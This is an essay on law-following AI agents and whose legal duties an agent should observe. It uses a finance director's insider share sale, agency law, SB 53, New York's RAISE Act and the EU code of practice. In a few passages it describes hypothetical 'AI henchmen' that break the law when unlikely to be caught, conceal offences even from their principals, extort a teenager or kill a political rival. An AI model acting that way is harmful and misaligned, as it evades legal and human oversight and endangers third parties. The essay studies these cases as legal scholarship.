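# Whose legal duties should an AI agent observe: its principal's, or only those that bind everyone?

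## The choice a designer of law-abiding AI agents must make

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, making purchases, filing documents or writing code, with little step-by-step direction. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it takes. Some legal scholars want developers to build these agents to obey the law even when their principals would prefer otherwise. Some legal duties, such as the duty not to defraud, bind everyone, but others bind a person only because of an office, a licence, a relationship, a regulated activity, a contract or a court order. A designer therefore has to decide whether an agent should observe its principal's duties or only those that bind everyone.

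Suppose the finance director of a listed company has seen bad quarterly results that the company will publish in nine days. She owns a large block of the company's shares and tells her AI agent, which has access to her brokerage account and her mail, to sell all of them today. She gives no reason, but the draft results are in her mailbox. Most shareholders could lawfully give this order, but insider-trading law bars a person in her position from dealing in the company's shares while she knows something important about the company that is not public.

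An instruction to "obey the law" doesn't settle whether the agent should refuse. A legal duty requires a particular person to do something or refrain from it, so whether the sale is lawful depends on whose act it is. The sale is unlawful if it counts as the finance director's own act. If it counts as the act of a helper with no post in the company, it looks like what brokers and assistants do every day, although a helper who knew about the results might break a different rule, the one against helping other people commit offences. The agent could know all of securities law and still lack an answer, because that law settles what finance directors may do, not whether the agent should count as one.

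### The law-following AI proposal

The proposal behind this debate comes from *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. They argue that in high-stakes settings, especially government, AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. They have in mind a system that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer, though they concede that a legal definition would have to be less demanding. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, divides law-following into refusing illegal orders and refusing illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The finance director's instruction may be an illegal order. If she had only asked the agent to protect her savings, and it had come up with the sale itself, the sale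 might have been an illegal means.

Earlier writers on machines and law mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on the ability of language models to read statutes and cases in ordinary language, look up changes and consult a lawyer when the question is hard. This makes the designer's choice more pressing. A programmer who hard-codes twenty rules picks each one knowing whether it suits the machine, but an agent that works from the whole body of law will keep meeting rules addressed to directors, doctors, trustees and litigants.

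The article contrasts law-following agents with what it calls "AI henchmen". A henchman is just as loyal to its principal, but it obeys the law only when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good. It avoids easily traced offences for the same reason that a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for such agents, because every legal constraint makes it harder for principals to get what they want. They also think software might make a better accomplice than a person. It has no selfish reason to testify in exchange for a plea bargain, its memory may be erasable, and it might hide the offence even from its principal, who could then plausibly deny all knowledge. In the finance director's case, a henchman would weigh the chance that a regulator notices the sale. It would decline if the chance were high, as a law-following agent would, so an onlooker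 could tell the two apart only when the chance was low.

The contrast concerns an agent's attitude to the laws that bind it, and leaves open which laws those are. An agent could refuse to break any law that applied to it and still sell the shares, if its designer had decided that the finance director's duty was hers alone. Neither of the article's two stories about henchmen raises this question, because they involve extortion and murder, which are wrong whoever commits them. In one, an agent extorts cryptocurrency from a sixteen-year-old. In the other, a team of military agents kills a president's election rival by steering his campaign bus off a bridge.

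O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to place duties on AI agents themselves. They coin the term "legal actor" for an entity whose actions the law attributes to it and on which the law imposes duties, whether or not it has any rights. A legal person has both rights and duties. They argue that the two need not match, since children have rights but owe fewer duties than adults, and the reverse is logically possible. In their view, an AI agent qualifies as a legal actor because it can reason about a legal rule and adjust its behaviour. They write that we blame the stabber and not the knife for a stabbing, but that if the knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They acknowledge that enslaved people are the historical case of duties without rights, and reject slavery as a model.

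Some participants at the Cambridge workshop feared that the idea would draw attention away from developers. Others thought it unworkable to give AI agents duties without any rights, since a fair finding that an agent had breached a duty might require something like counsel and an appeal. In their report of the meeting, O'Keefe and colleagues accept this point but maintain that AI agents could manage with far fewer rights than most legal persons have.

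Existing law offers some support for the category. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points to Spanish investment funds and communities of property owners, and to British authorised unit trusts, which are pooled investment schemes. None of these is a legal person, yet each has its own tax identity and can be sued or penalised, in the British case through its manager or trustee. These examples are good evidence that the law can attach a debt to something that is not a person. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because human beings read the rules and decide whether to comply for each of these bodies.

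### Which laws, and whose

O'Keefe and colleagues say they are uncertain which laws an AI agent must follow. They put the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) ahead of more specialised fields. They observe that it matters much more that an agent refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and that requiring it to obey literally every law may well be too burdensome. Their research agenda includes both this question and how much legal risk an agent may run. A year later the workshop report still listed the exact bundle of duties and rights among the open problems.

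This ranking sorts laws by importance, not by whom they bind. Insider trading shows the difference, since it is a serious offence but depends on the seller's position. The article comes close to the issue in one remark, that AI agents should follow the Constitution "if acting under color of law", meaning when they exercise government power. Constitutional limits bind governments but mostly not private people. So the article's leading case assumes that an AI agent can take on duties from the position it serves in. That leaves open whether an agent working for a private finance director takes on duties in the same way.

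The article's working test does not settle this choice either. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an AI agent as violating the law where a human who took similar actions would probably be violating it. This description applies whether the law actually imposes the duty on the agent or we only imagine that it does. The test's result depends on whether the imagined human, called the human comparator, holds the finance director's post or only runs her errands.

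The article collects other formulas that also leave unclear whose legal duties an agent must observe. One is a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that covered certain conduct by AI models that would be a crime "if committed by a human". A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI described lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the duties of "similarly situated persons", which could mean persons in a situation like the agent's or like the principal's. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, required compliance with "applicable laws", a phrase that doesn't specify to whom the laws must apply.

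Most crimes require a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, and people disagree about whether software can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that for many purposes designers could set the mental element aside and build agents that never perform the outward act. For example, an agent that never makes a false or misleading statement to obtain property complies with the law on deceptive business practices, whether or not it can have intentions. This approach fails for insider trading because the outward act is an ordinary sale, and an agent that never performed it could not sell shares for anyone. An insider's sale is wrong because of the seller's position and what she knows, so a designer who wants the agent to refuse it must give the agent some reason to consider both.

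### Why AI systems are not agents in the legal sense

One place to look for an answer is the law of agency, an old body of rules for people who act on behalf of others. Its standard statement in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a systematic summary of judge-made law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, shows that he agrees to have someone else, the agent, act for him and under his control, and the other person consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty.

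The definition requires two persons and the consent of both, and a computer program is not a person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that a program can be neither principal nor agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." It seems to follow that a finance director who sells through her AI agent is in the same legal position as if she had clicked the button herself. The act and the duty would both be hers, and the software would owe no duty to anyone.

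Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus but adds two cautions. First, the Restatement's words "at present" leave room for a different rule as the technology advances. Second, the Restatement cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side, such as John Fischer's argument that the law should treat a computer as it treats a human agent whenever the principal uses it in the same way. Other scholars agree with the Restatement. Anthony Bellia, for example, thought that the relation between a person and a bot with actual authority would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent. A possible compromise is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying the doctrine grows with the system's autonomy. But Kolt also reports Simon Chesterman's objection that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent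 authority, so the doctrine doesn't make the principal liable in the cases where an autonomous system causes the most trouble.

Most writers who draw on agency law for AI therefore borrow from it without claiming that it governs AI agents. Kolt uses it as an "analytic lens", an approach that O'Keefe and colleagues adopt. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat the law on human agents as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Engineers can then meet that specification with technical measures, such as restricting the interfaces through which software reaches other services, rather than with the incentives and penalties that the law uses to discipline human agents.

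Even as a model for AI agents, agency law gives a divided answer about whose legal duties count. A human agent has to obey only lawful instructions. According to a legal encyclopedia quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, an agent need not comply with an instruction that may expose the agent to criminal, civil or administrative sanctions, or with one that exceeds the legal limits on the principal's right to direct the agent's action. The first ground depends on the agent's own legal position, and the second on the principal's. Both grounds permit the agent to refuse but don't require it.

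### Three designs

The designer can build the agent in at least three ways. The literature on law-following AI has no settled names for them, so the names below are chosen for convenience.

Under the extension design, an agent refuses any act that would be unlawful if its principal did it. The finance director is legally barred from selling, so her agent does not sell for her.

An agent built on the independent-helper design refuses only what would be unlawful for an ordinary human helper without the principal's status. It sells only if an assistant with no post in the company could lawfully place the order, given what that assistant knew.

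Under the role-based design, an agent observes the duties attached to the job it is doing, whoever its principal is. If placing orders in a securities account counts as a broker's job, the agent handles its principal's order as a broker would have to.

### Refusing beforehand and answering afterwards

Deciding what an AI agent should refuse to do is separate from deciding who pays or goes to prison once it has acted. O'Keefe and colleagues offer law-following design as a complement to the background rules on liability for harm from AI agents, and do not claim that their proposal should change those rules. One reason to want a complement is that legal immunities often shield officials and the state after the event. Another, given in the workshop report, is that an AI agent may use criminal means to satisfy an innocent request, and it would then be unjust to hold the principal fully responsible.

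A Canadian case shows that who must pay for a chatbot's mistake has little to do with how the chatbot is designed. Desai and Riedl recount that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could have a discount, which the airline later denied him. The airline argued before a civil tribunal in British Columbia, in essence, that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Its ruling settled who was liable for the mistake, and would have made just as much sense if the wrong information had come from a printed leaflet.

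The same holds for the shares. A court could punish the finance director for the sale, but that does not show that her agent should have refused to make it. Nobody expects a telephone line to block an insider's order to her broker. Nor does the fact that no court could fine the software show that it was right to sell. Liability and the agent's duties are connected in one way, though. As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, the rule of respondeat superior makes an employer answer for an employee's torts only if the employee has committed a tort. Anyone who wants to extend that rule to AI agents must first be able to call the agent's own conduct tortious, and that too requires deciding which human being to compare it with.

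## Duties that bind everyone and duties that come with a status

Many legal duties are general duties, which bind everyone, so it makes no difference which person we compare an AI agent with. For example, a finance director may not defraud anyone, and neither may her assistant, her broker or a stranger. Status-based duties bind only people in a particular position, so one person may commit an offence by doing what her neighbour does lawfully.

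The distinction between general and status-based duties is useful because it reflects which facts an observer needs in order to judge an act, even though a lawyer could rewrite any status-based duty as a general one by putting the status into the rule, as in "everyone who is a company director must act in good faith". Someone who watches a seller lie about a car to get a buyer's money has seen enough to recognise fraud, but someone who watches a finance director sell her shares can't tell that anything is wrong until he learns who she is and what she knows. Legislators recognise the difference too. The US criminal code of 1948, as printed in the Statutes at Large, has chapters on perjury and piracy, and others headed "Public officers and employees" and "Professions and occupations".

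### Where status-based duties come from

Writers on law-following AI discuss public office more than any other source of status-based duties. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids prison officials from withholding treatment with deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a warden who wants to punish a prisoner for disrespect. She forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop his daily medicine, and his eyesight is permanently damaged. Forging the note might be wrong whoever did it, but the duty to keep supplying the medicine falls on the officials who hold him, not on a visitor who hears that he has run out.

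A professional licence brings duties of its own. A doctor must meet the medical standard of care and obtain a patient's informed consent before treating her, while a friend who recommends that she change her diet has neither duty.

Some duties come from a relationship of trust. Directors owe their company a duty of good faith, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that they breach it if they intentionally cause the company to break the law. Directors must also monitor the company for violations by others who act for it, a duty that a junior accountant ordinarily doesn't have. The ban on the finance director's share sale also rests largely on the trust that shareholders place in the people who run their company.

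Other duties apply to anyone who takes up a regulated activity. According to a federal notice on GovInfo, the Securities Exchange Act requires every company that issues registered securities to file reports with the regulator, while a family firm that has never issued any does not have to. Employers have duties that their customers lack. In California, for example, an employer may not adopt a policy that stops employees from reporting suspected violations of law to public bodies. Developing AI has recently become a regulated activity too. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places duties on "frontier developers", those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

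Contracts and court orders create the duties most specific to one person. A former employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may have to keep secret facts that a stranger who learned them lawfully could publish. If a judge orders a man not to contact his former wife, he breaks the law by calling her, but her cousin can still call her lawfully. Neither duty is written in a statute, so an AI agent could know every law in force and still not know that its principal had such a duty.

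### Duties to refrain, duties to act and duties nobody else can perform

Status-based duties also differ in whether they forbid or require an act. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for warning the authorities about catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by loss of control over a model, to a state office within fifteen days of discovering them. A developer would break this reporting duty by doing nothing, so an agent built only to refuse unlawful acts is better suited to prohibitions than to duties to act.

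Some duties to act allow another person to do the work. A company always relies on others to prepare and file its reports, and an AI agent could do much of that job. Other duties require the bearer's own performance. The SEC, the US federal securities regulator, made one such rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate reporting. *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* requires a company's chief executive and its chief financial officer each to certify the information in those reports. SEC regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, prohibit these officers from having anyone else sign for them, even under a power of attorney.

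An officer's signature on a certification matters because the officer is supposed to have made inquiries before signing. Cooley's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, a law firm's note, describes a complaint against a chief executive named Kushner. He allegedly signed an annual report and its certification without reading either, relying on a director's assurance that they were accurate. According to the complaint, the report contained misstatements that the auditors had pointed out to him and other executives earlier that day.

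One set of federal procedural rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, however, lets an authorised lawyer sign a document for a party. By signing, the lawyer certifies that he has read the document and that, to the best of his knowledge, it is true. The rules therefore give him a duty of his own when he takes over the party's task.

The finance director will have to certify her company's quarterly report when it is published. Her AI agent could draft the report, check the figures and remind her of the deadline, but it could not sign the certification for her, even if she told it to. Treating a principal's duties as its own therefore cannot mean that an agent should perform all of them. It can only help her with duties of this kind and decline to perform them in her place.

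### Which human?

The usual test for whether an AI agent has acted unlawfully is whether the same act would be illegal if a human did it. This works well enough for general duties, but applying it to status-based duties requires specifying who that human is. In the finance director's case there are at least four candidates, and the result depends on which one is used.

One possible comparator is the finance director herself. She would have broken insider-trading law by placing the order, so an agent that follows the extension design, which uses the principal as the comparator, refuses to place it.

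Suppose an assistant is asked to sell shares for a finance director, knowing both her position and that she has seen the unpublished results. He owes the shareholders nothing as a director, but he may not help her commit a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Aiding, Abetting, and the Like* (2014), a guide to federal accomplice law written for Congress, explains that an accomplice must know of the offence and consciously do something to help it succeed. An assistant who sells the shares could meet that description. His duty not to assist in crimes is a general one, but what it forbids him to do depends on her status, since he could sell the same number of shares for nearly anyone else. An AI agent designed to observe only general duties will therefore sometimes still have to refuse to help its principal breach a status-based one.

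The law on accomplices extends only some of her duties to the assistant. It deals with crimes, so he is not an accomplice if he knowingly helps her break an ordinary contract, although other rules may apply. Courts and officials also tend to be lenient with people in his position. The Congressional Research Service observes that accomplices sometimes escape liability because courts read a statute narrowly or officials choose not to pursue them, and that those who escape are usually victims, customers or subordinates of the main offender.

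An assistant who does not know the relevant facts, however, can place the order without becoming an accomplice, because he does not know of any offence. He may not know where his employer works, or he may know her job but not that the results are bad. An agent built on the independent-helper design could therefore either sell or refuse, depending on how much its imagined assistant knows.

It is harder to say what an AI agent knows than what an assistant knows. The finance director's agent has access to her mailbox, where the draft results are, but it may never have opened them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a rule under which an AI system knows whatever information someone has fed into it during use. Under that rule, the agent would know about the results only once it had read the draft. They also suggest asking what a reasonable person would have expected if he had "access to the same information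 and cognitive capabilities as the agent". That wording could cover an unopened message, which would make the agent more like the assistant who knows. But it specifies only the person's information and abilities, not whether he is a director, which is what matters here.

The fourth candidate is a professional doing the same job, in this case a broker. A broker is not an insider just because a client is one, but he may have to ask questions that a personal assistant could skip. Whether he must refuse depends on the rules for brokers. An agent built on the role-based design follows those rules, whoever its principal is.

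### A statute that had to choose

Congress had to decide which human a rule of this kind refers to long before anyone proposed applying one to AI. A federal statute punishes a person who causes someone else to do a criminal act. An early version covered anyone who caused an act which, "if directly performed by him", would be a federal offence. This wording was a problem for crimes that only some people can commit. An outsider who tricked a bank officer into doing something that is a crime only for bank officers could argue that he would have committed no offence by doing it himself.

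The U.S. Code covers an act that would be an offence "if directly performed by him or another". Congress added the last two words in 1951. According to a Senate report quoted in *United States v. Stites* (1964), some criminal statutes apply only to government officers, judges, witnesses or people connected with certain banks, and the change was meant to ensure that those who help in such crimes can be punished even if they could not commit them personally.

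The courts still had to work out what the words added in 1951 meant. In the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. William Ruffin* (1979), the crime concerned money from a federal anti-poverty programme, and only an officer, director, agent or employee of an organisation receiving the money could commit it. Ruffin held none of these positions. His co-defendant Defreitas did, as director of the training programme that had received the funds, but the jury acquitted her. The majority held that a person without the required status can be guilty of causing the crime through an innocent person who has it. The dissenting judge disagreed that the 1951 amendment had this effect.

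The finance director's case is the reverse of Ruffin's, because she has the status and the agent that carries out the sale lacks it. Even the pre-1951 wording would cover her, since the sale would be an offence if she performed it directly. But the statute determines only whether the person behind the act is guilty, not whether the one who carries it out should have refused. Changing "him" to "him or another" can bring a crime reserved for officials within the rule when an outsider causes it. A law that measures an AI agent's conduct against a human's must likewise specify whose status counts, and recent texts mostly do not.

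### The human in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 contains the best-known human comparator in current AI legislation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than a billion dollars in property damage. Such incidents include those in which a model, without meaningful human oversight, engages in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

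The statute does not describe this human, and a description is mostly unnecessary because the drafters chose crimes for which a person's status seldom matters. Directors, doctors and passers-by are all forbidden to murder and extort.

The question of whose duties count can still arise with theft. California's law of theft includes embezzlement, in which a person misappropriates property entrusted to them. Suppose a trustee sets up an AI agent to move two billion dollars from a trust into his own account, and nobody supervises the transfers. If the trustee made the transfers himself, he would be committing theft, but a clerk who made them honestly believing the money belonged to the trustee would not. SB 53 gives no basis for deciding whether to compare the agent to the trustee or to the clerk.

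Status can also make an otherwise criminal act lawful, as when a soldier kills an enemy in war. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so in those cases nobody has to decide whether the imagined human is a soldier or a civilian.

The 2026 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same comparator and four crimes as SB 53. Among other differences, it gives developers seventy-two hours to report critical safety incidents, while SB 53 gives them fifteen days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's notice.

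New York's first version was broader. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an online summary of that version, it covered conduct by an AI model that would be a crime under the state's penal code if a human committed it, if the harm was large enough. The penal code includes official misconduct, which only a public servant can commit. A court applying the first version to an AI agent that did a city official's work might have had to decide whether to imagine the human as holding the official's post. Amendments in March 2026 brought the text closer to California's. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), they limited it to specified criminal conduct. For most purposes the question no longer arises, although no one answered it.

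Both statutes compare a model's conduct with a human's to define a risk that developers must assess and report, but neither imposes duties on AI agents. The comparison applies only where a model acts without meaningful human oversight, which would exclude a sale that the finance director ordered and watched. The statutes show that legislators find the comparison workable for a few grave crimes, but they are poor evidence that it would work for the whole body of law, where many more duties depend on status.

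### "Similarly situated persons" in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (July 2025) covers more law and gives a little more detail about the person whose duties are used for comparison. It is a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The final text keeps the draft's definition of lawlessness, which refers to the duties of "similarly situated persons". It lists lawlessness, along with discriminatory bias and collusion between models, among the tendencies that may give rise to systemic risk.

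This definition also covers crimes that only some persons can commit. It refers to "persons" rather than humans, and elsewhere the Code uses "natural or legal person" for an outside evaluator, so the comparator could plausibly be a company too. An AI agent that prepared a company's reports to investors might be similarly situated to the company, which has a duty to file them, or to the clerk who usually prepares them.

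The word "situated" is compatible with all three designs. The phrase could refer to the principal, a helper, or a professional who performs the same task. The Code's glossary defines dozens of terms, including "near miss" and "similar model", but does not define this phrase.

The second part of the definition partly avoids this difficulty. Under it, a model is also lawless if it acts without reasonable regard to the legally protected interests of the people affected. In the share sale, we could ask whether the law protects the investors who would buy the shares before the bad news came out, without first deciding whether the agent counts as a finance director. However, "reasonable regard" is a looser standard than compliance, and people may disagree about how much regard a helper owes to strangers on the other side of a trade that looks lawful. The Code also asks developers to treat lawlessness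 as a possible source of risk, which is less demanding than requiring them to build models that never break the law.

### The human in the scholarship

O'Keefe and colleagues describe the human comparator in several ways. They warn that unless the law places duties on AI agents, these agents will owe less than "a human agent in an analogous situation" would, which they consider manifestly unjust. If "agent" has its legal meaning here, the phrase fits the helper better than the principal, and the human counterpart of the finance director's AI agent would be her assistant. Elsewhere they write of "a human in the same situation", which would fit either person.

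Their prison example, by contrast, brings in a duty that comes with a status. They replace the warden with an AI agent that runs the prison by sending orders to the staff, and ask what happens to the prisoner if this "AI warden" withholds his medicine. They compare the AI with the human warden it replaced, not with a warden's assistant, and the Eighth Amendment binds the warden.

The two descriptions are easier to reconcile when the principal is a government than when it is private. A government acts only through people, and the law places many of its constraints directly on them. The Eighth Amendment binds the human warden, who is also an agent of the state, so comparing the AI warden with "a human agent in an analogous situation" means comparing it with someone who has that duty. The finance director's duty not to trade is her own, and an assistant doesn't acquire it by working for her,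 so the same comparison doesn't give her AI agent that duty.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on using law to guide AI systems, describes one approach that holds an AI system to whatever law would bind it if it were a human. Its first examples would apply to anyone, such as making no fraudulent claims about a product and respecting copyright when building a website. Its next example is a system used in medical diagnosis, which should comply with appropriate standards of care and with the law on informed consent. Here the comparison also shifts from any human to a doctor, because the system is doing a doctor's work. This fits the role-based design, although the paper does not present it as a choice between designs. Its list of decisions for the designer includes the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation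 and the level of assurance, but not whose legal position the system should take.

### Fictive duties and actual duties

Comparing an AI agent with a human is one of two ways to make sense of the claim that the agent has broken the law. Existing law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so they currently have no legal duties to violate. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the Law-Grounding Problem. Under his Fictive Approach, an AI agent "violates" a law if a human who took the same action would have violated it. Under his Actual Approach, the law imposes duties on the agent itself, which it can violate in the same sense as a person can.

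O'Keefe finds the Fictive Approach attractive because it requires no new legal category and probably matches what people mean when they say a chatbot has infringed copyright. It also resembles how lawyers reason about immunity. The King of England may be immune from prosecution, but we can still ask whether he has acted unlawfully by considering what would follow if he were not immune.

The King's example also shows that the Fictive Approach is incomplete. When we imagine him without his immunity, we change one fact and keep the rest, including his office and his relationships. But an AI agent never had an office or relationship that the law recognised, so when we imagine a human in its place, we have to choose the human's status ourselves. The share sale is unlawful if we make the human a director, but lawful if we make him an assistant who knows nothing of the results.

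O'Keefe prefers the Actual Approach, at least in some cases. His strongest reason is that AI agents may come to act in ways that no human could. They might copy themselves and delegate work to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories. A jury would struggle to decide whether a human who did such things would have broken the law. Serving many people at once also makes an AI agent's status harder to assign. A human assistant usually works for one employer at a time, but a single AI system might serve a director and one of her company's shareholders in the same minute. Any status it took from its principals would have to change from one task to the next.

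He adds that the Fictive Approach cannot handle new laws written only for AI agents, since no human could violate them. Existing status-based duties raise a similar problem, because an ordinary assistant cannot breach a duty that binds only directors. Imagining that the assistant is a director solves that problem. But for a law that binds only AI agents, the imagined human would have to be an AI agent, which would make the comparison pointless.

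The Actual Approach does not settle the matter of status by itself either. O'Keefe's example is the claim that an AI "violated the Sherman Act", the main US antitrust statute. This claim makes sense once the law treats AI agents as capable of violating the Act, because its central prohibitions apply to persons in general. The claim that the finance director's agent breached the ban on insider trading requires more. Even if a statute made AI agents subject to securities law, a court would still have to ask whether the agent was an insider. The legislature would have to add that an agent takes on its principal's duties, has those of an employee, or must meet the standards of the job it performs.

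It could do so openly, in a rule addressed to AI agents as such, which is an advantage of the Actual Approach. The Fictive Approach can reach the same results only through the choice of imaginary person. Under either approach someone has to choose, and O'Keefe's two definitions don't settle the choice.

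## How the law attributes an agent's acts to its principal

Whatever legal position an AI agent turns out to have, the people it harms will want to know who must pay. Courts long ago solved much of this problem for human agents by attribution, which means treating an agent's act or knowledge as its principal's. Lawyers often call the agent's act the principal's act, but the rules of attribution do not imply that the principal's duties bind the agent. When an agent sells shares for a finance director, for example, treating the sale as her act does not mean that the agent must observe whatever duties bind her.

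### Ordering an act and employing the person who does it

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal may be directly or vicariously liable to a third party. Direct liability arises from the principal's own conduct, such as ordering the harmful act or carelessly choosing the agent. Vicarious liability arises from the agent's wrong, so a principal can be liable even after taking every precaution.

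Respondeat superior is the main form of vicarious liability. Under the American Law Institute's text, employers are liable for "torts committed by employees while acting within the scope of their employment". Section 7.07 defines an employee, for this purpose, as someone whose principal can direct how he does the work as well as what he does, whether or not he is paid. It also says that he acts within the scope of employment when he does work the employer assigned or follows a course of conduct subject to the employer's control, but not when he follows an independent course of conduct that he doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer's. A van driver who runs a red light on his delivery round and hits someone therefore makes his employer liable, but one who borrows the van at the weekend to help a friend move house probably does not.

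The rule applies only if the driver himself has wronged someone. His employer's liability is in addition to his own. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2024), a set of teaching notes, states, "An agent is always liable for the agent's own torts."

Section 7.04 covers acts the principal authorised, whether or not the agent is an employee. In Open Casebook's example, someone sends a terrible driver out with a pizza in an ice storm. The sender is liable if the driver hits a car, because the sender knows the driver is terrible and the roads are icy.

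The driver in that example commits a tort. Section 7.04(2) applies even when the agent has committed no tort, if the same conduct by the principal would have made the principal liable in tort. Suppose a homeowner knows that his cellar floods every winter but tells his estate agent to assure buyers that it stays dry. She has no reason to doubt him and repeats the assurance to a buyer. She has not committed fraud, because she believes what she said. The owner would have committed fraud by saying it himself, so section 7.04(2) makes him liable for her statement.

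This is similar in form to the extension design, since both judge the agent's conduct as if the principal had done it. But section 7.04 applies only to conduct that the principal authorised or later ratified. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wishes it to act in that way. The estate agent had authority because the owner told her what to say.

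### Knowledge

Attribution extends to what an agent knows. Under section 5.03, a principal has notice of a fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties to the principal. When a clerk in a bank's loan department opens a letter in which a borrower gives her new address, the bank has notice of the address, even if he puts the letter in a drawer and forgets it. The bank would not have notice if its lift engineer heard that she had moved, because customers' addresses have nothing to do with his work. Without such a rule, a company could avoid notice by having junior staff open the post. There are exceptions for agents who are acting against the principal's interests or who owe someone else a duty to keep the fact secret.

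Section 5.03 imputes an agent's knowledge to its principal, but not the principal's knowledge to the agent. The finance director knows about the bad quarter, but it doesn't follow from the section that her AI agent does. Whether the agent knows depends on what it has read, just as it would for the assistant in her office.

These rules fit software awkwardly because they describe the agent in terms of a human mind. Authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and the scope of employment depends partly on what he intends. The rules also presuppose that the agent is a person. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, rules out software as an agent "even when serving an intermediary function". A court that followed this view would not apply section 5.03 to a bank's AI agent. It could still find that the bank had notice, because a message that reaches the bank's computers is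 among the bank's own records. And if software is merely its user's instrument, as many lawyers think, its acts are the principal's own and do not have to be attributed.

### A bank that sends no notice

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a creditor thirty days from receiving a completed loan application to tell the applicant its decision. Suppose a bank leaves this correspondence to an AI agent. The bank turns down a baker who applied for a loan to open a second shop, and the agent closes her file without writing to her. She waits two months, believing the money is on its way, and loses a deposit on the premises. Respondeat superior doesn't make the bank liable for this, though it seems obvious that the bank should be.

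If a human clerk, rather than the AI agent, had failed to send the notice, respondeat superior would make the bank liable for any tort he committed against the baker. But the Act requires creditors to send the notice, and the clerk is not a creditor. An agent does not ordinarily take on its principal's duties merely by working for it, so the clerk owed a duty to send the notice only to the bank. The bank may discipline him for carelessness, but he committed no tort for which it could be vicariously liable.

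If we put the AI agent back in the clerk's place, there is a second obstacle, because software cannot currently owe a duty to anyone. Discussions of AI liability concentrate on this obstacle, but it makes no difference in the baker's case because respondeat superior had already failed with the clerk.

Section 7.04(2) comes closer to making the bank liable. The bank would be liable if its own directors had handled the letters and neglected to write, at least if a court is willing to treat a breach of the Act as a tort. But the section also requires the bank to have authorised the agent's conduct. A manager who tells the agent to stop sending refusals because they generate complaints has authorised the silence, and the section could then apply. If the bank told the agent to send every notice on time, the agent had no reason to believe that the bank wanted the baker left waiting, so an accidental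 failure to write seems to fall outside section 7.04 altogether.

The bank is liable because it breached its own duty. The Act required it to notify the baker within thirty days, and it did not. The Act makes a creditor that fails to comply liable for the applicant's actual damages. The baker does not have to show that the agent did anything wrong, or find out which clerk, program or contractor mishandled her file.

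A duty is non-delegable when its bearer stays liable for a breach even after handing the performance to someone else. Section 7.06 makes duties of protection non-delegable in general. If a contract or the law requires a principal to protect another person, the principal cannot avoid liability by delegating the task, whether or not the delegate is an agent. The dispute over whether software can be an agent is therefore irrelevant to this rule. A notice about a loan may not count as protection under section 7.06, but the Act has the same effect because it puts both the duty and the damages on the creditor.

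The word "non-delegable" is misleading, since the bank may delegate the sending of letters. If the AI agent had written to the baker in time, the bank would have done what the Act required. The finance director, by contrast, has to sign the certification of the quarterly report herself. Under section 3.04(3) of the Restatement, where the performance of an act is not delegable, an agent's performance of it "does not constitute performance by the principal". If her AI agent signed the certification, she would still not have performed her duty.

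### Must the software owe a duty first?

O'Keefe uses the tort requirement to argue for placing legal duties on AI agents. Some scholars would use respondeat superior to make principals pay for the "torts" of their AI agents, but an agent that owes no duties cannot commit a tort. O'Keefe accepts that courts could extend his Fictive Approach to cover these cases too. He prefers actual duties, partly because they would let courts apply respondeat superior as it stands.

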